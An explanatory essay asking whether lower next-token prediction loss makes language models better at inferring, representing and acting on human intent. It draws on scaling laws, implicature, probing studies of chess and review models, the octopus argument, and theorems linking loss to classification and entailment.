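# Does lower prediction loss on human text yield better models of human intent?

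## What prediction loss measures and what a model of intent would be

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, most of which people wrote for their own purposes, such as selling a bicycle or winning an argument. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, usually billions, that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token the writer actually used. Prediction loss measures how badly the model still predicts those tokens. Since writers have reasons for what they write, a model that predicts their words better might also better represent what they mean and want. The question here is whether it does, and whether any such improvement carries over to the people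 who later type requests into the model.

### Loss and bits per byte

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, which gives the probability of each possible next token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the opening "I like my coffee with cream and". If a model gives "sugar" a probability of one quarter and the writer put "sugar", the surprise is $-\log_2(1/4) = 2$ bits, or 1.39 nats using the natural logarithm. At a probability of one half, the surprise would be 1 bit. If the writer had put "gravel", to which a decent model might give one chance in a million, it would be about 20 bits.

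Pretraining loss is the average of this quantity over a long text of $T$ tokens that the developers kept out of training:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1 \cdots x_{t-1})$$

The technical name for prediction loss is cross-entropy loss. An encoding method called arithmetic coding can use a model's probabilities to compress a text, with short codes for what the model gave a high probability and long codes for what it gave a low one. The model's total loss on the text, in bits, is the ideal length of the compressed file.

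Loss averaged per token can't be compared directly between models that split text into different tokens. Suppose one model treats " sugar", with its leading space, as a single token and has a loss of 2 bits on it. Another splits it into two tokens, with losses of 1.5 bits and 0.5 bits. The second model's average is only 1 bit per token, but it predicted the word no better. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes corrects for this. Since " sugar" is six bytes long, both models have a loss of a third of a bit per byte.

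*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured 80 base models this way on text so recent that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. It reports compressed size as a percentage of original size. Since a byte is eight bits, multiplying that percentage by 0.08 gives bits per byte. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored best, at 6.00%, or 0.48 bits per byte.

Bits per byte is still not quite neutral between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. It is tokens per byte multiplied by bits per token, and Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that a tokenizer's effects on the two do not cancel. Untrained models that give every token the same probability have learned nothing, so a neutral measure would score them equally, but on English web text those with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens score best. The problem persists after training.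 Across 85 versions of one network that differed mainly in tokenizer, bits per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores on each of four benchmarks. Tan and colleagues, whose 80 models differ greatly in size, found a strong relation between lower loss on technical text and higher accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects (a rank correlation of −0.88 between loss and accuracy). The two findings are compatible because large differences in loss go with large differences in ability, even though small ones are rather weak evidence when the models use different tokenizers.

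Average loss combines everything that makes text predictable, which is a more general reason for caution that Trott also stresses. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer into three parts: answering in the expected format, picking the right option and spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the second. Modeling intent probably also depends on only part of the loss. In a transcript of two friends making plans, most of the loss comes from vocabulary, grammar and names, and only a little depends on whether one friend has just turned the other down. A model could lower its average loss a good deal without improving on that small part.

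### How loss falls, and why size does not settle it

Loss falls as models grow, and it falls regularly enough for developers to forecast it from small, cheap training runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues described the pattern in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised it in 2022. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, set out the revised form:

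$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens; researchers fit the remaining constants to data. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. $E$ is the loss that remains however large the model and the training text are, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one completely. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, is about $6ND$, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model means less text. By the figures in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly ten thousand times as many parameters.

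Two models of equal size can differ in loss, and a smaller model can beat a larger one. Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on four times as much text as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better with the same compute. Tan and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B and Marin 8B, which both have 8.0 billion parameters, and found that one compresses text to 6.79% of its size and the other to 7.16%. More than half of that gap comes from non-English encyclopedia articles, and the two models are nearly equal on English fiction and news. The choice of text therefore affects how models compare on loss, and for questions about what people mean, fiction or conversation would seem a better choice than source code.

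### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model is trained only to predict the next token. Pretraining produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant. Given "How do I get a wine stain out of a carpet?", a base model may continue with an answer or with another question about carpets, since human text contains both advice columns and lists of questions.

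Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. DeepSeek (2026) describes a typical sequence for its model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek first pretrained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. It then used supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token training, but on demonstrations of good responses. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the attempts that scored well more probable. The last step was on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and training moves its probabilities towards those of a teacher model. Many developers also train on preferences, which are judgements about which of two answers is better.

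The later training stages mostly aim at something other than predicting human text, so pretraining loss describes the base model rather than the assistant built from it. Tan and colleagues exclude assistants from their comparison for this reason. When an assistant misreads a request, the fault may lie in pretraining or in later training, and pretraining loss helps assess only the former.

### What a speaker means and what a user wants

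Theories of intent in language usually start with the philosopher Paul Grice. In his account, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends to produce some effect in a listener, and intends the listener's recognition of that intention to help produce it. A host who yawns by accident at the end of a dinner party may reveal that they are tired, but they have not told the guests anything. If the host yawns theatrically, so that the guests will see they are supposed to notice, the yawn means that it is time to go home. Communicative intent is what a speaker wants a listener to understand or do, partly by recognizing that the speaker wants it. In Andreas's account, a person forms an intention to convey something based on their beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, then produces an utterance.

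Speakers often mean more than their words state. Anna asks Ben to come to the cinema tonight, and Ben says, "I have to work." Ben has literally reported only a fact about his evening, but Anna hears a refusal. On Grice's account, she assumes that Ben is cooperating and therefore that his remark bears on her question. It does if work rules out the cinema, and Ben can expect her to see this. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature. A speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradiction ("I have to work, but only until seven"), which shows that it is not part of the sentence's literal meaning.

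Reading people this way draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict what they will do. The classic test is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 for use with children. In a simple version, Maria leaves her keys on the hall table and goes for a shower, and Tom puts them in a drawer while she is away. Anyone who says Maria will look first in the drawer is going by where the keys are rather than where she believes they are. Beliefs matter for understanding intent because people speak and act on what they believe. If Maria says she is going to get her keys from the hall table, she is sincere, even though the keys are no longer there.

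User intent is the outcome that a person wants from a request to a model. It differs from communicative intent, which is what the person wants the model to understand, though the two usually coincide. Suppose a tenant who wants a broken boiler repaired asks a model to translate a letter to the landlord into German. If the letter gives the wrong flat number, a faithful translation does what the message asked, but the boiler stays broken. The audience differs too, since the people who wrote the training text were writing to other people, while a user is writing to the model.

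### Inferring, representing and acting

"A model of intent" can therefore mean several things, three of which are useful to distinguish. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example in which someone writes to a model, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In the sentence before this, the person expresses pride in the work in one version and asks for blunt criticism in the other.

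A model infers the intent if it can identify it when tested. Asked what the first person is hoping for, it answers "recognition", or gives that answer a higher probability than the alternatives. A model represents the intent if the information is present in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers can check this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two birdhouse messages using the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but to find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the reply changes too, which they call steering. A model acts on the intent if its reply fits the intent by default, when nobody is testing its understanding. For example, it congratulates the proud builder instead of listing improvements. A model can represent the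 intent without reliably acting on it. In Kwon's experiments, a probe could read the intent in all six models, but three of them often offered feedback that nobody had asked for.

The answer to the title question differs by level because training on prediction affects each level differently. It affects inference most directly. If Anna's next line is "Shame, another time then", a model that has interpreted Ben's remark as a refusal will assign that line a higher probability than a model that has not. Training for lower loss should therefore favour inferring intent, at least where the intent affects the words that follow and simpler cues do not predict those words as well.

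Loss is less closely linked to representation. It depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, so two models with identical loss may produce their predictions differently, one by tracking what Ben wants and the other by drawing on a large stock of phrases that tend to follow "I have to work". Telling them apart requires examining their internals.

The pretraining objective may even work against acting on a person's intent. It favours the text a human writer would probably have produced next, and the replies people post to requests on the internet are quite often unhelpful or mistaken. A model could predict these replies perfectly and understand very well what the person asking wanted, yet still not provide it. Whether it does depends heavily on post-training.

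### What studies vary in place of loss

Studies of intent usually compare models with different parameter counts, or saved copies of one model from successive points in its training (checkpoints), without reporting loss for either. Across the 80 models that Tan and colleagues tested, a curve based on parameter count alone accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression. For single categories of text, the share ranges from 59% for non-English encyclopedia articles to 94% for biology preprints. Parameter count is therefore a good proxy for broad trends over dozens of models, but much less reliable in a study that compares three or four. Larger models also have more capacity for computation whatever their loss, so if they do better on implicature, the cause could be either lower loss or greater capacity.

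DeepSeek's models show that a larger model can have higher loss. On the company's private collection of documents, code and academic material, the 552-billion-parameter V4.1-Flash base model has lower loss, measured in bits per byte, than the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro. V4-Pro still scores higher on a test of factual recall, 55.2% to 42.3%. Comparing checkpoints of a single model is cleaner, because the architecture and tokenizer stay fixed while the loss falls, but everything else the model is learning also improves over the same period.

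Outsiders cannot find out the prediction loss of the strongest closed models, which companies offer only as a service. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no parameter count, compute figure or loss in its section on data and training. To calculate the loss themselves, outsiders would need the probability the model gave to each word of a text they had chosen. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, know of no closed model that has supplied such probabilities since the original GPT-3 and another early model, Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn. DeepSeek ran into the same obstacle and compared only its own models.

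Disclosure in general has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the average company 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and finds that training data and compute are among the subjects companies disclose least about. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee good documentation either. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 such releases and found that 37 adequately reported the size of the training data, but only two adequately reported the compute used for the final run.

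Anyone with suitable hardware can, however, measure an open-weight model's loss directly, as Tan and colleagues did. As of late 2026, researchers can test how the leading closed systems behave but cannot compare that behaviour with loss. Studies of open-weight models leave out loss mostly from habit. Some of these models, including the Pythia and OLMo families, also come with their training data and checkpoints, and a study that uses them could report loss beside every score with little extra work.

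## Why predicting text could require inferring the writer's goals

Knowing what a writer is trying to do often helps a model predict the next word. Suppose Anna invites Ben out and his reply begins "I have to work". If he is turning her down, he will probably go on with something like "so count me out". If he wants to come and is explaining why he'll be late, the next words might be "but I'm free from eight".

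### The best prediction averages over goals

Let $g$ stand for the writer's goal, which the model never sees, and $x_{<t}$ for the text so far. The best possible prediction of the next token is

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_g p(g \mid x_{<t})\, p(x_t \mid g, x_{<t})$$

The probability of the next token is a mixture, a sum over the goals the writer might have. Each term multiplies the probability of a goal given the text so far by the probability that someone with that goal would use the token next. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) uses the same idea with a document's context as the hidden variable. For example, if the context is friends in a bar, "beer" and "wine" become more probable next words.

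Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who answer an invitation as Ben did are declining it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose too that decliners always continue with "so" and everyone else with "but". A predictor with the right odds has an average surprise of 0.286 bits on the deciding word:

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.286$$

A predictor that assigns equal probability to the two goals has a loss of 1 bit every time, which is 0.714 bits more than the average loss of a predictor with the correct odds.

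There is a general limit on this cost. If a predictor knows how people with each goal write, but has the wrong probabilities $q$ for the goals themselves, its expected excess loss is at most the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\text{excess loss} \le \sum_g p(g \mid x_{<t}) \log_2 \frac{p(g \mid x_{<t})}{q(g \mid x_{<t})}$$

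For Ben this is 0.714 bits, the entire gap, because the next word fully reveals his goal. Usually a word reveals less. If half of all writers wrote "sorry" next whatever their goal, the excess on that word would be only 0.357 bits. The limit also applies to the total excess over the rest of the text, as long as the predictor updates its odds correctly as it reads. After "so", it assigns all its probability to Ben declining and predicts as well as the better-informed predictor. A model that can't keep track of goals has no such limit, and its excess loss grows a little each time the goal affects the next word.

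If one token in 2,000 is a deciding word of this kind, correcting the odds on all such words would lower average loss by 0.714/2,000, or about 0.0004 bits per token. For a model with a loss of 2 bits per token, that is a reduction of about 0.02%. Doubling the number of parameters cuts loss by about 5%, nearly 300 times as much.

So training does reward a model for inferring goals, but learning to do so barely changes its average loss. Two models could have almost the same loss even though only one of them recognizes a refusal. Inferring goals also reduces loss much less than learning common words and grammar does, so models probably learn the subtler kinds of intent fairly late. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that training also adjusts the computation at earlier positions to help with later predictions, so working out Ben's goal at "work" can improve predictions several words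 later.

### Where the argument is weak

The formula is true whatever $g$ stands for, even the writer's shoe size. But Ben's shoe size hardly affects his next word, so a model gains almost nothing by estimating it. Estimating his goals can help because people with different goals write differently.

Even then, a model could get the odds in the example right just by counting how often "so" and "but" follow "I have to work". Counting fails when the wording is new, and people decline invitations with far too many different excuses for a model to store them all, such as "My sister's in town" or "I've got the plumber coming". Inferring goals therefore helps prediction most in varied text, where stock phrases don't determine what comes next.

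Some goals never affect the text. Suppose Ben tells Anna he has to work, and he does, while Carl gives her the same excuse because he finds her dull. If men like Ben and men like Carl always write the same things before and after the excuse, a model can learn how common the two kinds are combined, but no amount of such text would teach it how common each is, because every way of dividing the total between them gives the same loss.

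Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove limits on recovering meanings that an utterance leaves open. They also tested models on lines from Chinese television subtitles, in which speakers often drop pronouns that the scene makes obvious. No model identified the intended pronoun much better than the simple rule of using the stated pronoun if there is one and guessing "I" otherwise. But the models received each line by itself, whereas a language model in training usually has the preceding text, which would often show who is being talked about.

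A predictor that knows the right odds can still be wrong about an individual. The ideal predictor in the example is 95% confident of a refusal even for the five people in a hundred who are coming. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, derives this kind of overconfidence from a mixture with two hidden states, and it persists even with unlimited model capacity.

### Evidence that models infer something about the writer

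Andreas argues that real language models do some of this inference. The people who wrote the training text contradict one another, but each of them is mostly consistent, so the first half of a document is evidence about the second. If an article starts by listing evidence that rutabagas are sentient, predicting the rest requires some idea of what else its writer would believe. Andreas claims that models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence the text the models produce.

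Andreas illustrates the idea with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles that were not labeled by author. The articles it then generated fell into the three types in nearly equal numbers. Halfway through an article, a probe could identify the type of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When he started the network with the average activations for the first type, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. This shows that prediction alone can teach a network to identify types of author, but he had designed the encyclopedia so that there was little else to learn.

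Product reviews are a more realistic case. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. Wanting to praise a product is a simple intention. But praise is easy to detect from words like "love" and "perfect", so the network may have learned more about word choice than about what reviewers intended.

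Andreas's evidence on beliefs comes from Belinda Li and colleagues, who edited a model's representation of a laboratory beaker from full to empty. The model then never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out. This is good evidence that the model tracked the situation the text described, but weaker evidence that it tracked what anyone believed about that situation.

Andreas's evidence for desires comes from questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model gave truthful answers about 38% of the time. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained the answers, so the model must have encoded more correct information than it produced with the ordinary prompt. Even with the professor prompt, it still got 42% wrong. Andreas says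 that all these experiments find only limited aspects of belief, desire and intention that are useful for particular tasks.

Chess gives a cleaner test because the moves don't include the players' ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on the moves of 16 million online games, only to predict the next character. A probe on the larger model distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%, so some of this information is easy to extract from the moves, but training added a good deal.

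Karvonen then changed the model's estimate of skill. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model beat the weakest version of the chess program Stockfish 16.7% of the time, possibly because the random moves resemble bad play and lead it to predict more bad moves. Adding a "high skill" direction to its activations raised the win rate to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, adding the direction raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%.

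This supports both of Andreas's claims for one hidden property of a writer, skill. But skill is not a goal, and nearly everyone in these games was presumably trying to win. The experiment also provides little evidence about loss. The probe did slightly better on the larger model than on the smaller one (90.5% versus 88.6%), but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Base models as simulators

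A model that infers what sort of person wrote a text and continues it accordingly may have no goals of its own. The pseudonymous writer janus set out this "simulator" view of base models in *Simulators* (2022), an essay on the website of the AI company Conjecture. On this view, a base model is roughly like the laws of physics, and the people whose words it generates are like the objects those laws govern. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that one could call such a model an agent whose goal is to complete text, but only in the sense that physics is an agent whose goal is for things to obey physical law.

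The encyclopedia network fits this description well. It had no beliefs about its little world, yet it could write as any of the three types of author. A base model may likewise continue a plea for help as a patient expert or as a bored teenager, depending on whose writing the prompt resembles, and its grasp of what the person wants could be the same in both cases. (The persona selection model extends this view to assistants, treating the assistant as one such character that post-training brings out.)

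The simulator view explains why a model can infer an intent without acting on it, but it doesn't show how good the inference is. A model could switch convincingly between an expert's style and a teenager's while inferring very little about what either of them wants.

### Whether text alone can teach intent

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text cannot learn what people mean. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, and understanding as working out the intent from the expression. Intents are about things outside language, and the training data consists only of expressions, so a language model is never given the intents behind them.

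Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, without ever seeing the islands. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can plausibly reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller tried a request like A's on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

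GPT-2's failure is now weak evidence, since current assistants give sensible advice about bears. But their success doesn't cleanly refute the argument either. Cheng and Cotterell point out that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone, and that post-training on human preferences gives them information about successful communication that raw text lacks.

The octopus also has less evidence about intent than a language model does, because people often write about what others meant. A novel may report that someone "said he had to work, which was his way of saying no", and advice columns often discuss what someone meant by a remark. Such passages put an expression next to a description of its intent. Bender and Koller consider a similar objection about programming. They claim that a model trained only on Java code could not learn to run it, and colleagues replied that published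 code includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input. They answer that developers would have to equip the learner to recognize and interpret these tests. That seems wrong for a next-token predictor. The expected output is part of the text, so a model that works it out has lower loss, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is.

They also argue that people keep forming new intents, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This rules out an octopus that works from a list, but not one that has learned general patterns, which are what the argument is about.

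Karvonen's chess models were trained only on strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and were never shown a board. Even so, a probe on the larger model identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. When Karvonen deleted a piece from the model's internal board, 92% of its moves were legal on the altered board. Without that deletion, only about 41% were legal on the same altered board, mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece. The model had learned a structure that exists outside the text and used it to choose its moves.

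Bender and Koller could reply that chess is a special case, because the moves determine the position completely, whereas no quantity of messages determines what a coconut looks like. That is fair, and they accept that language models learn "something about meaning". *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, says that it has sometimes involved outright confusion. One source of that confusion is probably that "meaning" covers both what words refer to and what people are trying to do with them. The octopus's difficulty is mostly with reference. A model doesn't need to have seen a cinema to predict that Ben is declining. It has to know how work, evenings and invitations affect one another, and text contains a great deal of evidence about that. The objection is stronger when an intent depends on something that nobody wrote down, such as which of three identical-sounding folders a user is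 looking at.

### Whether predicting a writer is harder than being one

Bender and Koller think prediction teaches too little, but Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the task has almost no upper limit. He rejects the common assumption that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. Someone can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but a model has to factorize the product to predict what comes next. Similarly, a scientist can report the result of an experiment after seeing it, while a model has to anticipate the result.

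Predicting which mistake someone will make also requires an accurate model of that person, but the predictor needn't be prone to the mistake itself. Yudkowsky compares this to an actress playing a fool without being one. On this account, predicting a person's next word means modelling the thoughts behind it, so a language model's representation of writers' goals could in principle become far more accurate than the writers' own understanding of them.

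Commenters mostly accepted that human ability is not an upper limit, but they disputed what follows from that. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that we can infer much from the difficulty of perfect prediction about models that are far from achieving it. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before choosing your own. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but you could win a third of the time by guessing. The same may be true of intent. Inferring what every writer intended would lower a model's loss, but a model may reach a respectable loss while doing very little of this.

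Jan Kulveit, another researcher, objected that models have limited resources and will use them where they gain most. He argued that the most efficient way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that caused it, while predicting a random error is like predicting lottery numbers. A commenter called Ward A noted that loss counts every word equally. After "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care whether the model knows the country, but training gives equal weight to predicting "rainy". This is the earlier problem of the one token in 2,000, now applied to training.

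A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that the post's title makes a claim about what trained models are, while the post shows only that their training task is prediction. The complaint seems justified. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander makes the general point by analogy with human brains, which evolution selected for reproduction, although people doing a maths problem are thinking about maths. Similarly, the training objective can't establish whether a model reasons about writers' goals.

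The actress comparison, at least, is testable. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves from the position and the players' ratings. It uses positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Probes of the network's activations detected 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, with about 96% accuracy on average, almost regardless of the rating. The network evidently still represents the threat when it predicts that a weak player will overlook it.

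The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Some of that gain may come from the retraining itself, because they had chosen positions that the network could already solve at high ratings and trained the layer on those solutions. But strengthening the relevant internal features without any retraining also raised the share, to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random features.

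In these positions, Maia-2 behaves much like Yudkowsky's actress. Kulveit's point about limited resources may explain why. One network has to predict players of every strength, and detecting a threat once and then adjusting the move takes less capacity than learning a separate representation of the board for each rating. Maia-2's task is easier than a language model's in one respect, since it receives the rating as an input and doesn't have to infer who is playing. If language models work similarly, a base model that predicts an unhelpful answer to a question may still represent what the person asking wanted.

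## What has been proved about learning meaning from next-word prediction

A perfect next-word predictor would behave as if it assigned the correct probabilities to a writer's possible goals, at least where those goals affect the words. Real models are imperfect, so it matters what a model must have learned when its loss is low but not minimal. Researchers have proved several theorems about this, mostly for simpler kinds of meaning than intent.

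### Loss and classification errors

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) proves a link between loss and performance on text classification, such as sorting film reviews into good and bad. The paper starts from the idea that predicting the next word can solve many such tasks. To classify a review, one could check whether ":)" or ":(" is more likely to come next. But most of the probability would go to words that begin sentences, like "The", so it works better to add "This movie is" to the end of the review and compare the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring".

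They call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it well. Let $\tau$ be the classification loss that remains even with the true probabilities, and $B$ the largest weight the sum needs. $B$ is large when the telling words are improbable, because small probabilities need large weights. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap, in nats per token, between the model's loss and the lowest loss possible (the $E$ of the scaling law is an estimate of that minimum). Finally, let $\gamma$ be roughly the share of the pretraining text that consists of texts like the task's. Then a linear classifier that takes the model's probabilities as input can achieve

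$$\text{classification loss} \le \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}$$

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total error in a set of probabilities for a given excess loss. The weights can magnify those errors by at most $B$. Dividing by $\gamma$ allows for the worst case, in which the model makes all its errors on the texts that matter for the task. If those texts make up a thousandth of the pretraining text, the model's excess loss on them could be $1000\varepsilon$ while it predicts everything else perfectly.

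Quartering $\varepsilon$ halves the second term and does not change $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.05 and the second term is 0.20, the limit falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Quartering $\varepsilon$ again brings it to 0.10, and no improvement in prediction can bring it below 0.05.

Inferring intent is sometimes a natural task in this sense. To find out whether Ben is declining, one could add "So Ben's answer was" to the exchange and compare the probabilities of "no" and "yes" as the next word. Inferring intent is not a natural task when the text leaves the intent open. If Ben and Carl write the same things, no added phrase will distinguish Ben's honest excuse from Carl's insincere one, and $\tau$ is large. The theorem also covers only a fixed set of categories, but a user making a request could want almost anything.

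Even for Ben, the guarantee is very weak. Suppose "yes" and "no" together get a tenth of the probability, so that $B$ is about 10, and that exchanges like his make up a thousandth of the pretraining text. To keep the second term down to 0.1, the excess loss could be no more than 0.00000005 nats per token. If the model's errors were spread evenly over all text, which Saunshi and colleagues think is more realistic than the worst case, 0.00005 would be enough, but that is still extremely close to perfect. The theorem also limits only how badly a model can classify, so a model with lower loss may still do worse than one with higher loss.

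Experiments support the idea behind the theorem better than they support its numbers. Saunshi and colleagues tested how well a small version of GPT-2 could be used to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. A classifier using only the probabilities of 30 or fewer relevant words was 82.6% accurate, or 85.4% with an added prompt. A classifier using all 768 numbers of the model's final internal vector reached 87.5% without the prompt, and retraining the whole model reached 91.4%. A few next-word probabilities therefore contained most of what the model represented about sentiment. Saunshi and colleagues also proved the same limit for a set of features computed from the model's word vectors, but the model's internal vector performed better than those features, and they could not fully explain why.

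### Entailment and the ideal speaker

One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, one can determine which sentences entail each other from the probabilities a perfect language model assigns. They offer this as an answer to Bender and Koller, because it means text alone can carry information about meaning.

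The idea is that people's reasons for speaking affect which sentences they put together. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" could naturally add "One is orange", but is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first sentence, or "I have a cat", which the listener already knows.

The proof assumes speakers who follow two of Grice's principles, to be informative and to be brief. A speaker who believes the world is in state $w$ produces a text $z$ with probability

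$$p(z \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(z; w) - c(z)\big)$$

$I(z;w)$ is the information the text gives the listener, measured by how much the text raises the log-probability the listener assigns to $w$. The cost $c(z)$ could be the length of the text, and $\alpha$ is the weight the speaker puts on informing the listener. Merrill and colleagues also assume that listeners take in everything the first time, so a sentence entailed by earlier ones gives them no information.

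For two sentences $x$ and $y$, with \$ marking the end of a text, the test is

$$\hat{E}(x,y) = \log p(xy) - \log p(x\$) - \log p(yy) + \log p(y\$)$$

The first two terms compare adding $y$ after $x$ with stopping after $x$. The other two compare repeating $y$ with stopping after $y$. Repeating $y$ conveys nothing new, so the second comparison depends only on the effort of saying $y$. If $x$ entails $y$, adding $y$ after $x$ also conveys nothing new, so the two comparisons are equal and the score is zero.

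Suppose speakers who have said "I have a cat" are 100 times as likely to stop as to repeat it. If they are also 100 times as likely to stop after "I have two cats" as to add "I have a cat", the score is $\ln(1/100) - \ln(1/100) = 0$. Now suppose speakers who have said "I have two cats" are as likely to add "One is orange" as to stop, but those who have just said "One is orange" are again 100 times as likely to stop as to repeat it. The score is then $\ln 1 - \ln(1/100)$, or about 4.6. In a later erratum, Merrill and colleagues noted that the score can also be zero for some rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

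A perfect model is a strong assumption. Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text the test would need if sentence probabilities were estimated by counting. Four-word sentences would require about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but they doubted that low loss would make the estimates good enough. The test needs the probability that someone says $y$ twice in a row, which people rarely do, so a model could get that probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

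The theorem is about literal meaning, and "I have to work" does not entail that Ben is turning Anna down. It also assumes that all speakers have the same goal, to inform efficiently, and differ only in what they believe, so there is nothing to find out about their goals. Anna reasons in the other direction, from what Ben's words literally mean to what he intends by them.

Another theorem in the same work does not need the assumption about Grice. It shows that an ideal model's probabilities determine any relation between sentence meanings if any two candidate interpretations of the language that disagree about the relation also assign different probabilities to at least one text. A version for goals would presumably need a similar condition, which the example of Ben and Carl would not meet. The proof does not give a method for extracting the relation from the probabilities.

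### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the four-term test to the smallest and largest models of six families, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The test data were four large collections of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second. The scores distinguished entailed pairs from the rest well above chance, though far from perfectly. In theory, entailed pairs should score near zero and most other pairs should score higher, but the entailed pairs scored higher than the rest.

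With the sign reversed, models that predicted a sample of web text better, measured in bits per byte, tended to detect entailment better on all four collections. Merrill and colleagues also found that one model, Pythia-12b, improved at detection during training, with a sharp rise on three of the collections at around one billion tokens. This is more direct evidence than most studies of meaning offer, because it uses measured loss.

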